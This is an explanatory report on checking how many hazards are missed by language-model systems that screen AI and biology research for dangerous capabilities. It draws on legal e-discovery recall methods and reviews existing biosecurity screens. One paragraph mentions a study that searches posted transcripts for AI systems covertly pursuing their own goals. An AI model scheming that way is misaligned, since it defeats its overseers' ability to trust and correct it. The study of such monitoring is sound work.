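# How to validate language models that monitor AI research for signs of dangerous capabilities

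## What does a research monitor do, and how are its errors counted?

A research monitor searches new scientific work for dangerous-capability signals, meaning content that suggests an AI system can, or soon could, help cause serious harm, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. The monitor collects papers, code and AI model releases and filters them. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) then scores what remains, and the monitor passes the flagged items to people.

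Anyone who relies on such a monitor needs to know how many hazardous items it misses. This is hard to measure because hazards are rare and nobody has time to read everything the monitor didn't flag. Lawyers had the same problem when they began using software to search companies' email and files for evidence. Over some fifteen years, they have developed methods for measuring what the software missed, and have often disagreed about them.

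### The stages of a monitor

The monitor first downloads items from preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review), journals, code-hosting sites and repositories of AI models. It cannot examine anything it does not download, and items can be missed for mundane reasons. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a census of biology models rather than a hazard alarm, left out 165 papers that had passed a first screening because Epoch would have had to buy each one separately.

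A filter then discards most of the collection with little computation, using keywords or metadata such as date and subject category. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched 52,713 biology preprints for research open to misuse, and their keyword list kept 2,361 (4.5%). They acknowledge that keyword matching misses relevant work that uses different words.

The language model receives the text of each item the filter kept, or sometimes only the title and abstract, along with written instructions, and returns a score or a label. The operator sets the threshold above which the monitor flags an item. A lower threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score 1,000 of the preprints that passed the filter from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and 232 of them averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. When Epoch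 AI screened abstracts, it let its model answer "Maybe" and kept those papers, reasoning that missing a paper was worse than screening an extra one.

People then read the flagged items and discard the false alarms. When a reviewer confirms a hazard, the monitor sends an alert to somebody who can act on it, such as a government office or the developer of the model concerned. End-to-end recall is the share of all hazardous items that make it through every step, from collection to the last human decision. It can be much lower than the language model's recall alone, because hazardous items can also be missed at the other steps.

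### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor covers 500,000 research outputs in a year, of which 50 are truly hazardous. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Suppose also that the monitor flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs. Each output falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 5,000 | about 5,045 |
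| Passed over (the null set) | 5 | about 494,950 | about 494,955 |
| Total | 50 | 499,950 | 500,000 |

The rows record what the monitor did. The columns record the truth, or rather the judgements that evaluators treat as the truth, which go by the name of reference labels. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, lay out the same table for documents in a lawsuit. The basic measures are ratios of its cells:

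- Recall is the share of all hazardous items that the monitor flagged: 45 / 50 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous: 45 / 5,045, or about 0.9%.
- Prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is truly hazardous: 50 / 500,000 = 0.01%.
- Elusion is the share of the null set that is in fact hazardous: 5 / 494,955, or about 0.001%.

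A precision of 0.9% means that reviewers dismiss about 111 items for every hazard they find. Precision is this low mainly because hazards are rare. With recall *r*, prevalence *p* and a false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged), precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If 10% of the items in a collection were relevant, the same monitor, with *r* still at 90% and *f* still at 1%, would have a precision of 91%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, there are 9,999 harmless items for every hazardous one, so false alarms far outnumber the hazards found. To reach even 50% precision without losing recall, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 5,000 to 45, or from one in 100 harmless items to about one in 11,000.

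Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on the staff available. In one series of tests that Oard and Webber cite, legal reviewers averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour. At 20 an hour, one person would need about 250 hours to review the flagged items, compared with 25,000 hours for the full 500,000. Technical papers would probably take longer. Still, the operator can see how much extra review low precision causes and plan for it.

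Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a monitor sorts correctly, is close to useless here. The monitor in the table is 99% accurate, but one that flags nothing would be 99.99% accurate, because it would sort 499,950 outputs correctly and miss only the 50 it should flag.

Elusion can make a monitor look better than it is in much the same way. The monitor that flags nothing has an elusion of only 0.01%. Oard and Webber warn that in a large collection with few relevant documents, a search can find none of them and still have low elusion. Subtracting elusion from 100% also doesn't give recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software discards 900,000 documents with an elusion of 5%, so it misses 45,000 relevant documents and its recall is 55%, not 95%.

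Recall is the most important measure when a single miss could be serious, but the operator cannot compute it directly. Once people have read the flagged items, the operator knows the top row of the table, but the 5 in the bottom row are among nearly half a million items that nobody has read. Lawyers can try to estimate that number with an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the null set and count the relevant items in it.

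### Electronic discovery

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a procedure called discovery. Electronic discovery, or e-discovery, applies this procedure to email, files and other digital records. The party that holds the documents must search them. The requesting party cannot see the collection, so it cannot directly tell what the search missed. A court can penalise the searching party for handing over too little or for including too much irrelevant material. Oard and Webber explain that the law requires reasonable steps, at an expense proportionate to the amount in dispute, rather than perfection.

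At first, junior lawyers read every document. As collections grew, firms ran keyword searches and read only the matches. In the 2010s they began using technology-assisted review, in which software decides which documents in a large collection are relevant or which ones people should read. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software vendor Relativity, describe an early design that is still in use. Lawyers label a training set of documents, and the software learns to imitate their decisions. They also label a separate control set, which is kept out of the training, to test how well the software predicts their judgements.

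The newest products replace the trained classifier with a language model. A user writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, the model labels the control set, and lawyers label the same documents without seeing the model's answers. The user then revises the prompt until the two sets of labels agree well enough. The scoring stage of a research monitor works in nearly the same way, with "hazardous" in place of "relevant".

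Research monitoring also shares a measurement problem with document searches in lawsuits. A web search engine does its job if the first few results are good, but a party in a lawsuit must find most of the relevant documents. It may have to defend an estimate of how much it found in one particular search of one particular collection, and evidence that its software usually beats a rival's is not enough. The operator of a research monitor likewise needs more than a good benchmark score, because a government cannot learn from that score how many of this year's hazards went unflagged, and outsiders cannot easily inspect the null set (the items the monitor did not flag).

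### Blair and Maron's experiment

The best-known evidence that searchers misjudge their own recall comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which tested IBM's search system STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents from the defence of a real lawsuit. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), the lawsuit was over the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system and had $237 million at stake.

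Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches and sent back what they found. The lawyers graded the documents and could ask for further searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the documents the searches had not retrieved, and had the lawyers grade these without knowing that they were samples. Over the 40 requests for which the researchers calculated results, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%, with recall for individual requests ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%.

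Even the 20% recall figure is probably too high. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be impractically large to give a reliable estimate. Blair and Maron therefore sampled only the parts of the unretrieved material they expected to be rich in relevant documents. They didn't count relevant documents in the other parts, so their recall figures are maximums.

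The searches missed many relevant documents because those documents used different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for the word "accident" together with relevant names. But people involved in the accident, who may have been to blame for it, had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the original search used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 other words and phrases that turned up more relevant documents. The researchers spent over 40 hours tracing the various names used for one device and stopped only because they ran out of time. Having the lawyers run the searches themselves made no clear difference. On five requests, they averaged 15.2% recall and the paralegals averaged 10.7%, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in such a small test.

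The lawyers had little reason to suspect any of this, because they saw only the retrieved documents, about four in five of which were relevant.

Blair reports that IBM had claimed recall of 80 to 90% based on internal studies. He also quotes the information-retrieval researcher Gerard Salton, who objected that the study's results were typical of working systems and even rather good. If Salton was right, the finding is more worrying, since it would apply well beyond one IBM product. But the study covered a single case with two lawyers. Later trials of keyword searching gave mixed but mostly similar results. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite average recall of 57%, 22% and 24% in three annual rounds that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran from 2006 to 2008.

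The experiment applies most directly to a research monitor's keyword filter. If the filter in the invented year had a recall of 20%, it would remove 40 of the 50 hazards before the language model scored anything. The scoring stage should suffer less from this problem, because a language model can often recognise an accident under another name. The overconfidence is harder to prevent, because the people who run a monitor also see only what it flagged. The lawyers were reassured by a high proportion of good documents, whereas staff who dismiss a hundred false alarms for every real hazard could easily conclude that a system that flags so much must be missing very little.

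### Where the comparison strains

Lawsuits are an imperfect model for this work. Hazards are much rarer than relevant documents in a lawsuit. Ahmadia and colleagues use 2% as an example of low richness, and the prevalence in the invented year is 200 times lower. Real figures are scarce, but *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article on research open to misuse, describes a survey that 155 life-science journals answered. Only 5.8% of them, about nine journals, had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years, though editors unfamiliar with the concept may have overlooked some. A lawsuit also has a mostly fixed collection of documents and an end, so the parties can measure once and stop, while new research arrives every day and its subjects and vocabulary shift. And some authors may not want a monitor to find them. Parties to a lawsuit may hide evidence too, and Oard and Webber mention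 the possibility of documents disguised as system files, but a court can punish a party that does this. The operator of a monitor will usually have no such power to punish an author who words an abstract blandly or leaves the dangerous result out of the paper.

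## Which monitors exist, and how well have they been checked?

The public systems closest to a research monitor each do part of its job. One scored biology preprints, another built a census of biological AI models, and a third rated such models by how much they could help someone cause harm. None of their builders has published an estimate of how many relevant items the system missed. Researchers using language models to sort scientific papers for less sensitive purposes have published such estimates, and some of the results are poor.

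### Biology preprints

Sharma and colleagues built the system that most resembles the monitor described above. It uses keywords to filter two years of preprints on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. The published keywords are names of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents from US oversight policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export controls. GPT-4.1 has scored only the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 preprints that passed the filter.

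Nine of the 17 scoring criteria describe what US policy calls dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate work that somebody could turn to harm, such as experiments that make a pathogen more virulent. Three cover pathogens that could start a pandemic. The researchers wrote the remaining five themselves, to catch abstracts that disclose too much practical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the flagging threshold of 3 applied to the average. (The repeated scores agreed fairly well on some criteria and badly on others.)

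Of the 232 flagged papers, 142 met a pandemic criterion, 114 a dual-use criterion and 53 a practical-detail criterion, and 13 met all three kinds of criterion. If 500,000 research outputs were flagged at the same rate, people would have about 5,200 to read each year, close to the 5,045 in the invented example. The real number would probably be lower, since few papers outside biology name a pathogen.

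The share of false alarms among the 232 flagged preprints is unknown, because the study has no large-scale human validation. Sharma and colleagues say they are not arguing that these preprints are dangerous. They also ran the system on a study of how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, and the study scored above 3 on three criteria. They describe it as legitimate public-health research, but say it discloses sensitive technical detail. No expert panel has judged whether the system was right to flag it.

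To check the scoring, the researchers assembled two control sets of 500 papers each. One was a random sample of the biology preprints the keyword filter had discarded, and the other was a random sample from arXiv, a preprint server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored the papers on the scale from 0 to 5. The discarded biology papers averaged 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001. The papers that had matched a keyword averaged 1.16 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b.

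These results show that the models give low scores to most papers with no obvious connection to pathogens. They are very little evidence of how often the models miss dangerous papers. Sharma and colleagues tested the scores statistically against random guessing, which would average 2.5, but a model that gave every paper a zero would easily pass that test. They also do not report how many papers reached the flagging threshold, and the number can't be worked out from the averages. An average of 0.020 over 500 papers and 17 criteria amounts to 170 points in total, so no paper could have reached the threshold, or as many as 56 could have, each with a single score of 3.

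A deeper problem is that they expected the discarded papers to contain nothing worth flagging, because none had matched a keyword. A test for misses has to question exactly that assumption. Nobody reports reading the 500 papers, so if the filter and the model had both overlooked a hazard, the low score would have looked like good news. (Even with expert readers, 500 papers would be a small sample for such rare hazards.)

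The keyword list could also miss papers that a monitor for dangerous AI capabilities should catch. Sharma and colleagues warn that existing oversight rules centre on listed pathogens, while AI models can now produce novel proteins and synthetic sequences that fall outside those rules. But they built their own filter from the same lists, so it could miss a paper about an AI tool for designing toxic proteins if the title and abstract named no listed agent.

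The researchers call the work ongoing and plan to replace the keyword matching with a method that compares meanings, to read full texts and code, and to compare the model's scores with expert labels. They have released their prompts, scoring rules and annotated data, so others could start the expert comparison now.

### A census of biological AI models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, catalogued biological AI models released since September 2024, from protein-design software to agents that plan experiments. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the catalogue. Epoch searched two academic databases and a chemistry preprint server and found about 34,000 candidate papers. GPT-5-mini screened the titles and abstracts, and in a second pass a language model screened the full texts of the remaining papers. Gemini 3.0 Flash then extracted details of each model,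 such as its training data and any safeguards against misuse.

The final database holds 1,196 models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, while 23% had openly released weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify a model). Epoch counted biological models of every kind, so inclusion in the database doesn't suggest that a model is dangerous.

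Researchers checked all the details for 72 models that Epoch considered notable, for example because their papers had over 100 citations. They also checked every database entry that listed a safeguard. This second check could remove safeguards that the language model had wrongly reported, but it could not find those it had missed in other entries, so the 3.2% may be too low. Similarly, if a monitor's staff read only the flagged items, they can correct false alarms but can't find items the monitor missed.

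Epoch's appendix gives the search terms and extraction prompts but reports no recall test. Epoch says it changed the search terms to improve recall, but gives no figure from before or after the change. It also added well-known models by hand, which made the database more complete but undermined the easiest test of the search, which would have been to hold back the list of known models and count how many the search found. The database records whether each paper was added by hand or by the automated pipeline, so Epoch may still be able to estimate recall roughly. The estimate would probably be too high, because famous models are easier to find than obscure ones.

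The only missing papers Epoch counted were the 165 still behind paywalls after staff had downloaded another 478 by hand. Epoch could count them because it already had their titles. Nobody has a comparable count of papers that the search terms missed or that GPT-5-mini rejected by mistake.

Prompts can give a false sense of security. Epoch's extraction prompt marks tools that predict the properties of pathogens as a high priority and tells the language model, "Do not miss models in this category." But the model received only papers that the search had found and both filters had kept, so the instruction could not recover a paper lost earlier.

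In a hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, an outside team informally compared two of Epoch's datasets (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026). The protein-engineering dataset included several versions of the protein-design tool RFdiffusion, while the general database of AI models listed only the original. The team concluded that broad registries undercount specialised tools, which is plausible, though one family of tools is weak evidence. They also complained that ProteinMPNN, an influential protein-design model, was missing from Epoch's data. But ProteinMPNN came out in 2022, two years before the period that the new census covers, so its absence doesn't show that the search failed.

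### Ratings of misuse potential

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index to assess which AI-enabled biological tools could do harm. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 890 tools through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions, and 45 through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131 unique tools. The team shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and selected 57 of those for assessment.

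These counts are the closest that any of the three projects comes to evidence about misses. If the literature search found none of the 241 tools that came from experts and the targeted search, its recall was at most 890 / 1,131, or 79%. The true figure would be lower, because some tools must have been missed by all three methods. Zakaria does not present the counts as a recall test, and the calculation would be wrong if the team credited experts with some tools that the literature search had also found. Still, it suggests that a monitor relying on literature searches alone could miss a fifth of its targets before a language model reads anything.

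The cut from 1,131 tools to 57 was much larger. The team chose the 57 to cover a range of tasks, tool types and misuse-relevant capabilities. That makes sense for a survey of the field, but a monitor has to find every dangerous tool, even when several do much the same thing. The team left 310 shortlisted tools unrated.

The assessors combined each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability into one score. RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, lists 13 of the 57 rated tools as Red, indicating high concern, and 15 as Amber, indicating a need for case-by-case follow-up. If Red tools were as common among the 310 unrated ones, there would be about 70 more, but this is only an illustration because the team did not choose the 57 at random. A Red rating also does not confirm a hazard. Zakaria describes the index as an aid to deciding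 which tools deserve deeper assessment, including attempts to make them do harmful things under controlled conditions.

The index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. Without the names, an outsider who knows of a dangerous tool cannot check whether the index caught it, and the builders of other monitors cannot use the 13 Red tools as test cases.

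RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. Eventually, automated web searches will look for new tools, and a language model specialised in the field will read their technical descriptions and help decide which ones experts review first. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see the detailed assessments. If RAND builds all of this, the observatory will be much closer to a full research monitor than anything else in this section.

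RAND's description gives no error rates, as one would expect for an unfinished system, but it also doesn't explain how RAND will test the language model's choices. Expert review will expose false alarms, but it will expose misses only if the experts also look at some of the tools that the model ranked low. As a first test, RAND could run the new pipeline on the 57 tools and see whether the 13 Red ones come out near the top. However, 13 is a small number, and people had already found all of those tools.

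### Code, model releases and incidents

People can also release a dangerous capability as code or a downloadable model without writing a paper. Epoch's automated search would miss such a release because it looks for papers. No system that searches code repositories or model releases for dangerous capabilities appears to have a published error rate, and there may be no public system of this kind.

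Scanners for malware do exist. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face is the only major site for sharing AI models that has built-in scanners. They look for files that would run malicious code on the computer of anyone who opened them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents another detector for the same threat. Its builders reported the malicious models they found to Hugging Face, which removed one of them within two days. So the last stage of monitoring, in which someone receives an alert and acts on it, already works for malware. But these scanners do not examine what a model can do, so a model that could help design a toxin would pass as long as its files contained no malicious code.

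Monitoring a model is no easier after its weights are released. The developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights and cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers monitor use indirectly by studying how people abuse similar models that run on company servers, examining modified versions that users post publicly, and sharing warnings with one another. It acknowledges that these methods miss much of the use, and it calls such monitoring "methodologically underdeveloped".

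Other projects look for incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search transcripts of AI conversations posted on the social network X for signs that an AI system was covertly pursuing its own goals. They argue that real-world evidence is needed because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that would not occur in ordinary use. Such a monitor can reveal problems that no research paper describes, but only after the AI system is in use, and only if users notice something odd and post it.

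*Unintentional AI safety research*, an old forum post, proposed monitoring AI research in general by training a language model to read technical AI papers and report findings that matter for safety, with researchers correcting its choices. The post lists "How would you know if it's working?" as an open question and does not answer it.

### Systems with published error rates

Researchers can measure how many relevant papers a filter misses when such papers are common and their labels are uncontroversial. *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several versions of a language-model filter for finding papers about nudges, which are small design changes that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The version with the highest recall read only the title, abstract and introduction, and it found 72% of the relevant papers.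 Giving the model the full article reduced recall to 51%, possibly because the extra text interfered with classification.

The most cautious version classified each paper seven times and took the majority answer. Every paper it accepted was relevant, but it found only 12% of the relevant papers. In the invented year, a filter with that recall would keep 6 of the 50 hazards. Because a paper needed at least four of the seven votes, the filter would reject any paper that the model recognised only occasionally. An operator without labelled test papers would have seen that every accepted paper was relevant but, much like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment, would not have known that most of the relevant papers were missing.

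The full-text test used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. A newer model would probably find more. The results on voting and full texts may not hold for other models, so the builders of each monitor have reason to run the comparison themselves.

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) used a validation method that would be easy to copy. A language model sorted abstracts about agent-based modelling, a kind of computer simulation, into biology and everything else. Annotators then labelled random samples from both groups without knowing what the model had decided. Of the abstracts the model had accepted, 95% were about biology. Of those it had rejected, 11% were about biology, a figure known as the elusion. The researchers tolerated this because a missed abstract only made their dataset smaller, whereas a wrongly accepted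 one contaminated it. For a hazard monitor, missing a relevant paper is worse than wrongly flagging an irrelevant one, yet none of the three biosecurity projects has published a comparable check of rejected items.

The closest parallel in purpose is horizon scanning, the search for early signs of new technology. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence tools* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs for finding new medical technologies. SCANAR collects news articles. AIDOC ranks items from news, patents, funding calls or trial registries by their similarity to items an analyst has already marked as relevant. The analyst reads from the top, marks more items, and has AIDOC rank the rest again. Recall therefore depends on how far down the list the analyst reads.

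The researchers tested AIDOC by replaying 12 finished scans in which an analyst had already judged every item, along with four public datasets from systematic reviews. On average, the basic version had found 85% of the relevant items by the time half the list had been read, and 96% by three quarters. But results varied widely. Reading half the list found 97% of the relevant trial records about AI technologies, but only 53% of the relevant news about quantum technologies, barely more than the 50% expected from reading in random order. The last relevant quantum article did not appear until 99% of the list had been read. A research monitor that performed well on virology could fail just as badly on chemistry or hacking, so its operator would need a separate recall figure for each kind of hazard.

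Schmidt and colleagues also show that an analyst who knew when to stop could have skipped around 65% of the reading and still found 95% of the relevant items. In a live scan, nobody knows when the 95% mark has passed. When the researchers added a statistical rule to decide when it was safe to stop, the analyst could skip only around 20% of the reading.

Even these figures are limited, because a single analyst labelled each scan and the recall figures leave out any relevant items that the original search failed to retrieve. The scans were also small enough to read in full, with 1,727 trial records in one and 261 news articles in another. In the scan with the rarest targets, 5 of 677 funding calls were relevant, which is still more than 70 times the prevalence of hazards in the invented year.

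| System | Material scanned | Decision-maker | Check for false alarms | Check for misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint screen (Sharma and colleagues) | Titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints | Keyword list, then GPT-4.1 | Two control sets of 500 papers, scored only by models | No recall estimate; the controls assume that the discarded papers are harmless |
| Census of biological AI models (Epoch AI) | About 34,000 candidate papers | Language models, on abstracts and then full texts | People reviewed 72 notable models and every reported safeguard | No recall estimate; staff added known models by hand |
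| Global Risk Index (Zakaria) | 1,131 biological AI tools, of which 57 received ratings | Human assessors | No error rate published | No recall estimate; the counts suggest that the literature search found at most 79% |
| Risk Index Observatory (RAND) | New tools found on the web (planned) | Language model, then experts (planned) | Expert review (planned) | None described |
| Nudge filter (*Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models*) | Biomedical papers | Language model | Precision of 72% with full texts, 100% with voting | Recall of 12% to 72%, depending on the version |
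| Biology classifier (*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*) | Abstracts on agent-based modelling | Language model | Blind check of accepted abstracts: 95% correct | Blind check of rejected abstracts: 11% wrongly rejected |
| AIDOC (Schmidt and colleagues) | News, trial records, funding calls and journal articles | Analyst, reading in the order the program suggests | The analyst judges each item read | Replay of finished scans: recall of 53% to 100% after half the reading |

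## Who decides what counts as dangerous, and how reliable are the labels?

To calculate recall, an evaluator takes the papers that a reviewer called hazardous and finds the share that the monitor also flagged. This treats the reviewer's labels as the truth, but Grossman and Cormack call it a "convenient fiction" that such labels are infallible. The same monitor will have a different recall if a different reviewer labels the papers, or if the same reviewer uses a different definition of hazardous.

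Suppose the 50 hazards in the invented year are the papers that meet a strict definition, and the monitor flagged 45 of them. A looser definition adds 50 borderline papers, of which the monitor flagged 20. Its recall falls from 90% to 65%, although it flagged the same papers. An operator who can choose the definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the higher recall.

### Official policy, capability thresholds and severity scores

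Government policy on dual-use research is an obvious source for a definition. Until recently, US policy relied heavily on lists of dangerous agents. In July 2026, the government replaced it with the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), which drops the lists and defines dangerous research by its likely results. An experiment meets the new definition if it has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which hosts it can infect, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

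Lists are easy to apply, since two readers will nearly always agree on whether an abstract names anthrax, but a list cannot include an agent that nobody has made yet. The new definition can cover such an agent, but each reader has to predict what an experiment might lead to. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In 2025, US agencies suspended 40 projects under an earlier order with similar wording. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and critics doubt that this work is high-risk.

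The new policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It does apply when someone proposes to make a dangerous agent that came out of such research. A monitor that counted only prohibited research as hazardous would therefore miss most papers about AI tools for biological design, however capable the tools were.

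Capability thresholds start from the AI system instead. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six abilities that should trigger strong precautions. One is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Others concern cyberattacks, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion.

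Karnofsky also wants each threshold to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the weapons threshold, an AI model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Without such tests, Karnofsky argues, phrases from the company frameworks of the time, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", leave too much room for interpretation. But someone labelling papers for a monitor can't run such a test on every model they read about. They can only judge whether a paper suggests a model might be near the threshold, which is a much vaguer question.

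A third option is to have experts grade severity. RAND's Global Risk Index lists 13 biological AI tools as Red and 15 as Amber, so the number of hazards is 13 or 28, depending on whether Amber counts. Grades let an evaluator calculate recall separately for the worst cases, but they still depend on what the experts consider in scope. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, concentrates on tools that help design or modify biology and mostly leaves aside tools for benign classification, interpretation and quality control. Several of RAND's Red tools predict which mutations could help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Someone sorting tools by function could easily classify these as analysis tools and miss them.

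### One paper under several definitions

The bat coronavirus study that Sharma and colleagues ran through their system shows how much depends on this choice. It examined how a relative of the virus behind COVID-19 enters and replicates in bat and human cells and evades their defences.

| Definition | What it classifies | Does the bat coronavirus study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use and pandemic criteria based on the 2024 US policy (Sharma and colleagues) | Titles and abstracts | Yes. It scored above 3 for altered host range, altered tissue tropism (which tissues a virus infects) and pandemic potential |
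| Practical-detail criteria alone (Sharma and colleagues) | Titles and abstracts | No. None of the three criteria that flagged it belongs to this group |
| 2026 US policy (United States Government) | Research projects | Probably not, if the researchers only observed an existing virus; possibly, if they altered it |
| Capability thresholds (Karnofsky) | AI models | No. The study is not about what an AI system can do |
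| Severity ratings (RAND) | AI-enabled biological tools | Out of scope |

These answers are all valid because they address different questions. A monitor for AI capabilities might reasonably ignore the study, but an evaluator who counted the study as a hazard would record a miss.

The choice of criteria changes how many of the 232 preprints that GPT-4.1 flagged count as dangerous. Of these, 200 met a dual-use or a pandemic criterion (56 met both), and the other 32 met only a practical-detail criterion. Requiring all three kinds of criterion would reduce the count to 13.

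The operator should write down and date its definition of "dangerous" before anyone draws a test sample. Sharma and colleagues published their study in May 2026 using criteria from the 2024 policy, which the government replaced two months after the study came out. If an operator switches to the new definition, a change in recall from one year to the next might come entirely from the switch.

### How far human reviewers agree

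Experts disagree even when the definition is fixed. Grossman and Cormack cite one study of legal review in which human reviewers found 59% of the relevant documents on average, with individual results ranging from 25% to 80%. In another study, the average was 50%. The reviewers in both studies read the documents themselves, so bad search terms cannot explain the misses.

Some of those misses were careless, but others reflected differences of opinion. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams label the same collection, no more than about 70% of the documents one team calls relevant are also called relevant by the other. They found the same kind of disagreement among lawyers, archivists and intelligence analysts.

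This limits what a recall figure can show. If one expert's labels serve as the reference, an equally good second expert would be expected to score about 70%. A monitor that scores 70% may therefore be about as good as another expert. A score of 98% would be a reason to check whether the labels were independent of the monitor.

Grossman and Cormack illustrate the danger with a deliberately absurd case. A copy of the reference labels has 100% recall against those same labels, but at most about 70% against an independent set. If 30% of the positive labels are removed from the copy, it still has 70% recall against the original, which may look respectable, but at most 49% against the independent set.

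They suggest a better comparison, in which two qualified teams independently label the same sample. One team's labels serve as the reference, and the evaluator scores both the other team and the software against them. If the software does at least as well as the second team, it has matched human review. They said in 2020 that nobody had yet used this comparison to validate a finished review. For a research monitor, it would mean reporting a second expert's recall next to the monitor's, so that readers could see how much of the shortfall comes from disagreement between experts.

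The 70% figure comes from other fields and may not apply to hazard labels. Experts probably agree on clear cases, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. On borderline papers, they may agree less than lawyers do, because experts have to predict what a stranger could do with the information, while a lawyer only has to decide whether a document is relevant to a known dispute.

The new US policy could eventually supply useful labels. Researchers who apply for federal funding must state in writing whether their project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. An independent review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. These audits would provide a rare source of expert judgements on work that nobody had flagged. However, the labels would cover funding proposals rather than published papers, and the government may keep the sensitive ones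 secret.

### How far a language model agrees with itself

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. To measure the agreement between GPT-4.1's three scores for each paper, Sharma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative alpha means the runs disagree more than chance would predict. For scores from 0 to 5, the study used a version of alpha that penalizes large gaps between scores more than small ones.

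The correction for chance matters a lot when positives are rare. Suppose two runs each flag 10 papers out of 1,000, and five of these are the same. The runs agree on 990 papers, or 99%, but 985 of those are papers that neither run flagged. If each run had flagged 10 papers at random, they would disagree on about 20. They actually disagree on 10, about half as many, so alpha is about 0.5. This better reflects that only half of the papers flagged in each run were also flagged in the other.

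GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.797 across the 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues follow the convention that alpha must be at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. No criterion reached 0.80. Seven exceeded 0.67, and an eighth rounds up to it.

The two lowest values were for criteria that the researchers wrote themselves: 0.33 for routes to synthesising or acquiring a dangerous agent, and 0.40 for details that would help turn it into a weapon. These are among the things a monitor would most want to recognise consistently. The researchers blame both the model and their own loose definitions. (Several dual-use criteria also have different names in the results table and in the model's instructions. Criterion D6, for instance, is "immune evasion" in one and "altered tissue tropism" in the other, so it is hard to tell what some of the scores measure.)

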